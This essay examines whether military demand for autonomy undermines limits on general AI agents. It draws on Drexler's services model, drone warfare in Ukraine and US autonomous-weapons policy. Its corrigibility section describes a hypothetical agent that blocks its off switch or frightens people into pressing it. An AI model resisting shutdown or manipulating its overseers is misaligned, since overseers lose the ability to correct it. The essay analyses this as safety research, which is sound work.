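# Military demand for autonomous AI and the states likely to refuse limits on AI agents

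## AI services, AI agents and states that refuse limits

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking many actions with little human direction. Some agents do a single job, such as steering a drone, while a general agent could act across most domains. Researchers who study the long-run safety of AI worry most about general agents, because a very capable one with a badly chosen goal might work against people and resist correction. Some proposals for safe advanced AI would therefore have people rely mostly on AI services instead of general agents. A service performs a bounded task on request and then stops. A law or treaty would forbid or limit general agents (an agent restriction). Governments would use highly capable services for surveillance, planning and protection, so that an agent somebody built anyway could not gain decisive power (a services-based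 defense).

Military demand is the obvious obstacle to such a plan. A machine that needs no operator keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link and can react faster than a person. The states with the strongest armed forces are also roughly those best able to build general agents, so the governments whose consent matters most may have the most reason to refuse.

### Two military examples

An intelligence officer gives a program ten thousand satellite photographs and asks which ones show armoured vehicles. The program returns a ranked list and does nothing more until someone makes another request. The program is an AI service, and would still be one if it became far better at the job than any human analyst.

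Suppose instead that a headquarters instructs a system to keep a division supplied through the winter. The system reads stock reports, books trains, negotiates with contractors and sends drones to inspect a damaged bridge. When it finds signs that the enemy has the railway timetable, it breaks into an enemy network to find out how the enemy got it. A system that chose all these steps itself, rather than having the headquarters choose them, would be a general agent.

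Some drones can fly the last few hundred metres to a tank unaided after a pilot has selected it. This is narrow weapon autonomy, in which one function of one weapon is autonomous. These drones are neither AI services nor AI agents. Military experience with such weapons is only indirectly relevant to general agents.

### Drexler's services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) gives the fullest account of a world that runs on AI services. Drexler objects to the usual picture of superintelligent AI as a single mind-like agent that keeps rewriting itself. He argues that AI can take over more and more of the tasks in AI research and development, so the technology improves at a growing pace without any individual system having to modify itself. The result is a large collection of services, including one that develops new services on demand, and together they can do whatever a general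 intelligence could do. Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. It still includes agents, as one class of product among others.

The line between a service and an agent is less clear than the supply example suggests. Peter McCluskey, who has written about the model on his blog, Bayesian Investor, distinguishes the two by a system's goals, not its knowledge. Software becomes more like an agent as its goals cover more domains and longer periods. A translation program may store an enormous number of facts about the world and still aim only to translate the next sentence. But McCluskey noted in his January 2019 review on the blog that memory complicates this test, because once software keeps information from one task to the next, people find it hard to tell whether its goal is still narrow. Drexler also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe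 agents. This calls for care from engineers, but it is a bigger problem for diplomats, because a treaty that restricts general agents has to draw the line somewhere, and a government that dislikes the treaty will dispute where.

### Whether general agents are worth building

In section 12 of his report, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler responds to arguments that agents with artificial general intelligence (AGI) are inevitable, either because self-improving AI would become one or because they would be too useful to resist. He answers the first argument with his account of automated research, in which the research process improves without any single system having to improve itself. On usefulness, he argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or disarming an opponent. None of these tasks requires every competence at once, and a developer who can produce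 new services on demand can meet new needs as they arise. He grants that military competition is a stronger drive than scientific curiosity, but denies that it calls, in itself, for open-ended and self-directed agents.

AI services also have practical advantages. Engineers can test the components separately, reuse the ones that work and have independent systems look for faults in one another's proposals, whereas a single opaque agent gives them fewer places to check.

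Section 12's claim is narrower than its title. Drexler compares AI services with one particular design, an agent that modifies itself and develops its own capabilities within a single system. A general agent need not do that. In the next section he writes that agent services which are artificial, intelligent and general "are surely useful", and he counts them as part of CAIS. Section 12 therefore gives an army a good reason to avoid a self-rewriting superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to do without a general agent that a company has built, tested and put on sale. Any reasonably broad restriction on agents would cover that product too.

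Drexler also expects people to try to build even the dangerous design. AI services make it easier to build, many people dream of building it, and he thinks they will probably succeed "unless actively prevented". Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), summarised the expected motive as "if only for the lulz". Drexler's answer is to have security services in place before the agent appears.

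The main reply to this line of thought is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It argues against "tool AI", an older idea similar to the services model, put forward by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows the answer to its user, as a map program proposes a route. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought tools could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than agents. Gwern thinks people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, because agents will be more intelligent and faster.

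Gwern's argument from intelligence begins with a short proof. An agent can always choose not to act, which makes it equivalent to a tool, so it must do better than a tool wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. Gwern then lists many machine-learning results in which systems do better when they choose which data to study, how long to compute or which experiment to run. His clearest case is the Go program AlphaGo, which became about as good as a professional by training on records of human games, then superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained.

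Most of that catalogue weakens Drexler's case less than it seems to, because it concerns choices made inside a computation or during training. Drexler holds that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that AlphaGo used, is compatible with the services model. AlphaGo is something like a service, since it receives a board position and returns a move. Gwern's evidence supports the view that the best systems will have learned by acting, but it does not settle whether the finished systems must act in the wider world. For armed forces, that depends mostly on speed.

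### Speed in battle and the choice of strategy

Gwern's argument from speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a human step takes up a share *h* of the total time, speeding up the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. If a person accounts for half the time, for example, the process can become at most twice as fast. The pressure to remove the person therefore grows as the machine improves. In a hypothetical case, a defensive gun needs ten seconds to track and classify an incoming drone, and its operator needs ten more to approve the shot. Removing the operator halves the reaction time. If better software cuts the machine's part to one second, removing the operator cuts the reaction time from eleven seconds to one.

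Gwern applies this to "free markets or military uses" alike. Citing press reports, he describes a US Air Force that could not hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and signs that operational pressure was leading the overseers to approve decisions without real scrutiny. He allows that regulation, or the fear that an enemy might hack a whole fleet, could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

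Drexler agrees with much of this. In Section 27 of his report, on whether competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI, he divides decisions into tactical and strategic ones. In tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance and high-frequency trading, speed is critical, and whoever fails to use machine control may lose. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and criteria that are often ambiguous. Drexler argues that leaders can benefit from machine intelligence in these decisions and still keep control, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

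He answers the objection about speed with the example of American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which provides for overwhelming counterstrikes at very short notice. Leaders can take their time deciding on a strategy that includes instructions for fast action. He thinks surprises that demand a completely new strategy within seconds should be rare, especially for leaders who have had superb advice beforehand, and that under real time pressure a leader could still pick by instinct from a menu of good options. Senior people will also want to keep their authority, and unless they are highly confident that an AI system shares their preferences, each further transfer of control brings more risk for less benefit.

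Drexler's argument is persuasive about what presidents and chiefs of staff will want, but it shows less about general agents than it first appears to. A commander can make every strategic choice himself and still give the execution to a general agent, as the headquarters did with its winter supplies. Leaders would then have ceded nothing that Drexler calls strategic, yet the army would be running the kind of system that an agent restriction forbids. Drexler also suggests that human-approved strategies could allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances, but a broad enough permission of that kind is hard to distinguish from delegation.

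The boundary between the two levels may also move. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that AI will take on more of the cognitive side of war until the pace of combat strains or exceeds what people can manage, though he thought this might take several decades. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, most current drones still have a remote pilot, but competition might force armed forces to hand control to machines. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Scharre is a vice president, had raised the same possibility earlier. CNAS (2021) reported that Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outruns human control a battlefield "singularity", and that some Americans speak of "hyperwar". The analysts feared that people might then lose control over escalation and find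 it harder to end a war. Escalation is a strategic matter, so if events at machine speed can decide it, Drexler's division no longer protects human control of strategic decisions as he intended. These are forecasts, however, and if the change takes decades, there is time to make rules.

In his review, McCluskey imagined people checking each stage of an AI-run search for a cancer cure. This might slow the cure by hours or months, and he expected most people to accept that delay for safety. He could not think of a realistic case in which delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent. The exchange that followed his review produced two examples, high-speed stock trading and, as an especially risky case, military AI. The argument was that military goals are harder to specify than profit, but that workable proxies probably exist and the incentive to get ahead of a competitor is strong.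 This argument came without data, but war does differ from medicine in that an opponent determines how much delay is tolerable. McCluskey put the chance that CAIS and ordinary vigilance would avert a global catastrophe at around 50%. He also suggested that if developers find they must give their systems broad goals to compete, this would be a warning sign that something is wrong with the services model.

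### What Drexler has revised

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had changed the field. He still thought that the services model described how people develop and use AI. But he had expected specialised systems for specialised jobs, and now a single model could translate, summarise and write code. He conceded that this largely, though not entirely, undermined his argument that general agents would be more complex to build than services. General agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and he thought their development likely even though services had reduced their value. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful unitary agent would be better than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused agents. He did not revisit Section 27, so his claim about strategic decisions is unchanged from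 2019.

Drexler's later writing discusses governments and institutions more. In December 2024 he wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that AI may transform military and economic affairs so deeply that nations must rethink their strategies. *how and why to read drexler on ai*, by an enthusiast for this work, singles out "structured transparency", meaning methods that let rivals verify each other's commitments and so step back from a race. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes Drexler's newest argument as a turn from single systems to an ecology of them, and to the institutions people need to direct it. This later work relies more on agreements between states, which a state can decline to join.

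### Four ways to hold out

A holdout state is one that keeps a restricted capability, which it can do in four ways. First, it can block the agreement. Governments discuss autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) under the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, where decisions require consensus, so one state can stop a text that all the others support. Second, it can decline to join, since a treaty binds only the states that join. Third, it can accept the rule but exempt its armed forces. Fourth, it can join and later withdraw, which arms treaties commonly permit after a notice period.

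The ways a state can refuse limits do different damage. Blocking a rule leaves no state bound by it. A state that stays out remains free while its rivals are bound. An exemption is the easiest to overlook because the state still appears among the rule's supporters. A state may also withdraw after others have given up the capability because they relied on its promise. The term "refuse" does not cover a state that signs and cheats in secret, which is a verification problem.

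How much one holdout matters depends on what the agreement restricts. A state that keeps landmines has one more way of holding ground, but the mines don't help its laboratories or economy, and its neighbours know what mines do and can buy equipment to clear them. A general agent has many more uses. The system that manages supplies could also search for flaws in foreign software or help design the next generation of AI. In Section 31 of his report, Drexler accepts that AI applied to AI research could open a large gap between the leader and the runner-up, and that a strongly lopsided advantage in hacking, economic production or strategic planning could be decisive. States that had kept the agreement might then fall behind in many fields at once, including AI research, which determines how fast they can catch up. Software is also easy to copy, so if someone steals a general agent from a holdout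 state, both will have it.

This reasoning assumes that general agents can do something important that services cannot. If Drexler is right that they can't, a state that refuses limits gains little, and the states that accept them lose little. If Gwern is right that they can, the states that accept limits are at a disadvantage wherever they compete. Among governments that can afford either kind of system, Drexler's view implies that military demand for autonomy should be strong in weapons and weaken as decisions become broader and slower. Gwern's view implies that demand should spread upward into planning and command, and that legal limits should weaken as it does. The questions are which of these is happening and whether any major power has given up a capability that its own forces believed they needed.

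## Jamming, speed and onboard autonomy in the drone war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have both worked hard to build drones that can operate without a pilot. Their war is therefore a good test of Drexler's argument, which predicts strong demand for autonomy in weapons and weaker demand in planning. Jamming cuts the pilot off from the drone, and in some kinds of combat the pilot reacts too slowly. These problems have different remedies, though people often confuse them. Jamming is not a reason to remove a pilot who still has a working radio link.

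### How a drone loses its pilot

Much of the fighting relies on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. The pilot's commands and the video both travel by radio. Many drones also use satellite signals such as GPS to find their position. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on these frequencies. As the drone nears the jammer, the noise drowns out the pilot's signal, the picture breaks up, and the drone usually misses or crashes.

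The fullest account of the jamming problem is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. Russian troops protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot may fly a drone for kilometres without trouble and then lose it in the last seconds, when steering matters most. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones.

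Links also fail without jamming. Hills and buildings block the signal, and steep dives can break the satellite connection of the Hornet, a Ukrainian strike drone that carries a Starlink terminal. Even an intact link can lag by two or three seconds, and a truck moving at 80 km/h travels roughly 45 to 65 metres in that time.

### What each added function replaces

The simplest remedy for jamming is a fiber-optic drone, which trails a thin cable that carries the commands and the video. It has no radio link to jam, and the pilot makes every decision until impact. The cable adds weight, and Bondar (2026) notes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that it reduces payload and limits endurance. Russia has nonetheless produced such drones in large numbers, so jamming alone does not force an army to hand decisions to software.

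Visual navigation replaces GPS with a computer on the drone that works out its position by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images. Ukraine's long-range drones need something like this to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 km wide, often along a route of more than a thousand waypoints. People choose the target and the route. For the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, analysts prepare a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages. CSIS found that an operator still flew most final approaches by hand.

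Terminal guidance steers the drone in place of the pilot over the last stretch of its flight. The pilot marks a truck on the screen and switches the guidance on. One algorithm then tracks the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. Because the pilot can do this from outside the jammer's range, losing the link no longer ends the attack. A person has chosen the target, but nobody can call the drone off once the link is lost. The Russian Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, has a cruder version. Its operator also picks the target, but the software only follows a moving patch of high contrast and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor.

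Onboard target recognition takes over the pilot's job of spotting targets. A neural network trained on battlefield footage marks objects that resemble military vehicles, on average from about a kilometre away. If the drone's link to the pilot works, the software proposes a target and the pilot accepts or rejects it. If the link fails and the software is set to attack without approval, the drone is an autonomous weapon, because people have decided only where and when to send it and what sorts of object it should hit. Both arrangements can use the same hardware and much of the same software, so it is hard for an outsider to tell from the drone alone which one an army uses.

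Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes Pasika, Ukrainian coordination software that lets one operator manage dozens of drones instead of the usual one. The operator remains in charge of the group, whereas drones in a true swarm would divide the work among themselves. CSIS found only small experiments with true swarms in Ukraine. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that it had fielded one, and the Ukrainian soldiers she consulted could not confirm any use.

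### Hit rates, numbers and costs

CSIS reported that terminal guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. The second claim nearly follows from the first, because if each drone hits with probability *p*, an army needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit. That is about eight drones at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent.

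These figures come from people who use or sell the equipment. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module, told the Kyiv Independent that the hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent, based on preliminary results from one brigade. No controlled comparison supports either set of numbers. Brigades that get new modules early may also have better crews or pick easier targets, and a "hit" means landing within a reasonable distance of the target, which may leave a tank damaged but repairable. CSIS's interviewees said highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without any guidance, so for them the gain is closer to a doubling. Much of the benefit seems to come from making average pilots as good as excellent ones. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day.

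The modules can be worth buying even if their claimed hit rates are greatly exaggerated. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, and it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by a larger proportion than it raises the cost of the drone. A $100 module adds a fifth to the cost of a hypothetical $500 drone, so it breaks even if the hit rate also rises by a fifth, for example from 15 to 18 percent. At the claimed hit rate of 75 percent, the cost per hit would fall from about $3,300 to $800.

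Estimates of how many such drones are in use are poor. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built or contracted that year. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that Kyiv aimed to have AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets and that neither side was using AI drones at scale. In August 2026 Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described target lock as a feature of many Ukrainian drones but gave no number.

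Basic onboard autonomy has become cheap in Russian drones. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya now carries some AI by default. An early Molniya cost a reported $300, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The more sophisticated Lancet costs an estimated $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 and about 400 Lancets. Over half of the AI-related components that Bondar traced in Russian drones came from US-based companies, and most were ordinary commercial electronics.

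### Weapons that choose their own targets

The strongest evidence of a weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own concerns Russia's V2U, a small attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 km. Ukrainian specialists who took apart drones recovered in October and November 2025 found an Nvidia computer but no modem or other means of communication, so no operator could have flown them remotely or approved their targets in flight. Software reportedly recovered from the drones includes a network for recognising vehicles and people. Bondar writes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The qualifier is justified because the missing modem does not show whether the software searches for targets or homes in on a place that planners chose before launch.

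In May 2025 seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. Bondar treats this as autonomous target selection by a group, but a remote operator could have intervened, since V2Us recovered in June and July still contained mobile-network modems. She also suggests that the drones keep formation by recognising markings on one another's wings, though she says this is an inference.

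Other observers were more doubtful. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published in the same month as Bondar's study and based on more than a dozen interviews, reported that neither army had a weapon that navigates, detects, selects and strikes by itself. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said in the article that the automatic decision-making component was still missing. But a Ukrainian developer it quoted thought both sides already had the capability and used it little. The disagreement is partly about whether using a few crude drones counts as fielding such a weapon.

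In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a disputed claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said that in about mid-2024 a Ukrainian unit near Chasiv Yar sent out ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode", with no connection to an operator and permission to destroy anything they found in a set area. According to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*, other drones later flew over and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". Kokhanovskyy was not present, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

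He added that Ukraine never used the method more widely. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that one academic inferred the test must have shown the value of keeping people involved. Two or three hits from ten drones is an unimpressive result, but Ukrainian rules also forbid fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, which could also explain why the method did not spread. Officials and defence companies have discussed loosening those rules.

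The Hornet is harder to classify because accounts differ on how its targets are chosen. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes says Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto whatever military targets they find. Zhluktenko says the operator picks the target through Starlink, and the software finishes the attack if the link drops. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, he maintains that every system now in use keeps significant human involvement. He is closer to the operations than the Janes analyst, but he serves in an army whose government denies using autonomous weapons.

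The claims of a "first" in these stories are also doubtful. A United Nations panel had already described Turkish-made drones in Libya that could attack without a data link, though Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) noted that the panel did not establish that they had killed anyone. By November 2026, even campaigners for a ban were saying that self-targeting drones had appeared only in select instances, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

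### Where speed matters

Navies faced the speed problem decades ago. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, which leaves a sailor almost no time to recognise it, get permission and aim. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, therefore has a mode in which it detects, tracks and fires on its own. The crew decides when to switch it on. Automated defences also make mistakes. In 2003 the software of American Patriot missile batteries misclassified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as enemy missiles, and the batteries shot them down.

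Small interceptor drones raise the same problem in the trenches. Both armies already have interceptors that lock on to a flying target and pursue it. The Fourth Law has proposed sentry drones that would watch the sky in front of a trench, take off by themselves and collide with an incoming FPV drone. Kokhanovskyy is building a 64-drone interceptor battery that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) appeared beside a report of 655 Russian drones in three nights. A crew that has only seconds for each target may also face too many targets.

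Some writers conclude from such cases that the slower side must delegate more to machines. Gerald Mako argues in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that once one army fields swarms that attack without approval, its opponent will feel compelled to automate its defences. He fears the same runaway escalation as the CNAS analysts, and likens it to a stock-market "flash crash" driven by trading programs. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

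Skipping human approval saves a large share of the time only when approval takes up much of the task, as Amdahl's law shows. An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h that comes into view 500 metres from a trench arrives in 18 seconds, so a ten-second approval uses more than half the time available. A winged drone flying at the same speed to a depot 40 km away takes 24 minutes, and skipping the same approval would save less than one percent of that. Strike drones of this kind operate without a human because the link fails or there are too few pilots, and reaction time matters very little.

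Even in the trench, the need for speed justifies less autonomy than it seems to. Software has to steer the interceptor because a person is too slow, but a person can decide hours earlier to attack any enemy drone that approaches the trench. That permission covers a small space and a short list of targets, so it is much narrower than letting a drone hunt for soldiers across a district. The hard part is telling enemy drones from friendly ones.

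In much of the war, the limit on drones is target recognition rather than jamming or speed. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed Russian tanks that human pilots could spot. Recognition becomes unreliable when a target fills only a few pixels, and good thermal cameras are expensive to put on drones that are destroyed when they strike. Software trained on green fields can make mistakes in snow. After Ukraine attacked Russian airbases in June 2025, Russian crews put tyres and unusual paint on their aircraft to make them harder to recognise. Removing the human pilot solves none of these problems, and it makes drones less effective where the software is worse than the pilot at recognising targets.

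So far, jamming explains both sides' choices better than a race in reaction speed does. Ukraine also has a reason to delegate that has little to do with speed: it is short of soldiers and would like one operator to run many drones. Russia has more people, yet it built the V2U drone. Speed could matter more if interceptors become the main defence against large attacks.

### What commanders ask for

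Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their central aim was to take soldiers out of direct combat, which they called a necessity given Russia's numbers. They wanted autonomy in every function that made operations more effective, with people still deciding whether to engage. "It’s not about reaching 100% autonomy, it’s about being efficient on the battlefield," Tsvok said in an April 2026 AP interview about Ukraine's battlefield AI.

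Remote control can meet part of this demand. Zelenskyy said that ground robots had supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026, including supply runs and medical evacuations. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry, using ground robots and FPV drones, all operated remotely. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported a combat test of an AI system that navigates for a ground robot. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, wants robots to take a Russian position without infantry within a year.

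Procurement rules also encourage autonomy, even if no one intends them to. In March 2026 Fedorov, then minister, ordered the General Staff to list only the technical characteristics that units need. A ranking built from combat data then determines which drones the state buys, as izvestia.kiev.ua's *Міноборони радикально змінює підхід до закупівель дронів для ЗСУ* reported. If terminal guidance raises the hit rate, the ranking favours drones that have it. Fully autonomous drones would presumably gain the same advantage if they also hit more often, and the only obstacle would be the legal ban on autonomous final targeting.

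None of the drone functions needs a general agent, and engineers have moved away from broad systems. Bondar said in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* that Ukrainian developers first planned one huge platform that would do everything, then turned to small models that were cheaper and easier to retrain. A larger model also needs a heavier computer and more power, which leaves less room for explosives, and the computer is destroyed with the drone. The V2U, the most autonomous drone in the war, may select its own targets but can do little else.

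A general agent could in principle do all the staff work behind a strike, including reading the intelligence, choosing the refinery, plotting a thousand waypoints and writing the 15-page plan. So far the demand for AI in this work appears to be for services that assist staff. Ukraine's defence ministry wants AI to analyse the situation and help people decide, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*. Russia adapts general-purpose language models, including Llama and DeepSeek, into custom applications for its government and armed forces, but Bondar describes no system there that runs operations on its own. A restriction on agents could therefore leave the drones in this war unaffected. It would matter in headquarters, where the radio links work and waiting ten minutes for approval rarely loses a battle.

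## Weapons that must work without a link and systems that must obey a stop command

A Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance keeps flying at its target after jamming cuts off its pilot, and nobody can call it back. Soldiers value this resistance to jamming, but AI safety researchers want people to be able to stop any capable system at any time, which is impossible once a weapon has lost its link. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, has had a written policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012.

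### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can apparently satisfy the requirement by judging well where, when and against what to activate the weapon. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary on the 2023 version, Scharre (2023) points out that the phrase has not changed since 2012 and is central to the American position in the UN talks.

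The directive's main control is a review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt, as are supervised defensive weapons that fire at equipment and not at people, such as a ship's gun against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover the early science and technology phase. Human Rights Watch (2023), which supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the directive an inadequate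 response to the ethical and legal problems they raise.

The rule on ending an attack requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get new input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 text limited only the time, and Scharre reads the added limit on area as ruling out weapons that roam without bounds. He also notes that the testing standard became softer, since tests once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do.

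Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive incorporates the Pentagon's AI principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior. This principle covers malfunctions better than changes in circumstances. A drone that is working as intended may still need to be stopped because a ceasefire has begun or a bus full of civilians has stopped beside the target.

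### The missing rule on lost links

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, which include most armed drones. If the communications link degraded or failed, the weapon could not select and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already chosen. Weapons had to meet this condition to skip review by senior officials, but a service could still ask those officials to approve a drone that would select and attack its own targets after losing contact.

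The 2023 text has no such clause. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from review only if its designers intended none of its modes to be autonomous. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails therefore still needs senior approval, and the practical result is close to that of the 2012 rule. But the new exemption depends on the designers' intent, so the two texts treat accidents differently. The 2012 rule governed what a weapon would do after losing its link, and would have directly addressed a drone that picked a new target because of a software fault. The 2023 text covers that drone under the general duty to minimize failures.

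The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. The same entry says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. A designer could reasonably read this as permission to build a weapon that keeps operating through jamming. The text does not require the weapon to stop when it loses its link, as long as it remains within its time and area limits. Once it passes those limits without a link, it must break off because it can't get new input.

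Both versions mainly regulate who selects the target. A drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous under the directive because a pilot picked its target, so it does not need the senior review even though nobody can recall it in its last seconds. The 2023 text also relies more on communications. Scharre explains that supervised defensive weapons once had to be in the same place as people, who could shut down a faulty one by hand. The weapons may now protect an installation from elsewhere over a network.

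### Whether the directive has changed since 2023

In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In mid-August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official index, still listed the January 2023 version. It is unclear whether the department has issued a replacement since.

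A targeting doctrine that the Joint Staff revised in April 2026 may indicate what a new version might contain. The doctrine is unpublished, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. Bloomberg's story, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that the doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. People monitoring a system can control it only if they can see what it is doing and get a stop command through to it, so the proposed arrangement would depend even more on the link.

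Tan (2026) argues for a different change, updating the definitions, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that Congress had begun work on its own rules.

### Corrigibility

AI safety researchers want AI systems to have a property they call corrigibility, a term whose technical use was introduced in *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. The paper calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. An agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches the agent off or changes the goal.

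The paper sets out four conditions for a corrigible system. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive the people in charge. If a safety measure such as an off switch breaks, the system tends to repair it or at least warn them. It preserves their ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

These conditions are hard to build into an agent that maximizes a numerical score. Suppose the agent expects a score of *a* if it carries on and *b* if someone presses its off switch. If *a* is larger, the agent gains by blocking the switch. If *b* is larger, it gains by getting someone to press the switch, perhaps by frightening them. The paper examined designs that add a correction to make the two scores equal, so that the agent gains nothing either way. But an agent indifferent to its switch has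 no reason to keep the switch working, or to build one into the machines it makes. The paper does not give a complete solution.

A remote weapon's radio link is part of its off switch. A drone that continues after losing the link isn't disobeying an order, because none has arrived. It meets the definition's first condition but conflicts with the last, since it keeps using force while its operators cannot correct it. A strictly corrigible system would at least try to restore contact, but the definition does not specify what it should do in the meantime.

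Today's drones operate where people can't correct them, but they are too simple to resist correction. The paper's main worry is an agent that understands its off switch and has a reason to disable it.

### What silence means to a drone

A drone that receives nothing cannot tell whether nobody sent a stop command or a jammer blocked one. A fixed rule for what to do during silence therefore produces the same behavior in both cases. The drone may be able to detect the jamming, but that does not reveal whether an order was lost.

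If a weapon halts when it loses its link, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it continues, nobody can recall it while the jamming lasts. An enemy who can imitate the stop signal can also halt any weapon that obeys every stop signal it receives, even when its link is good.

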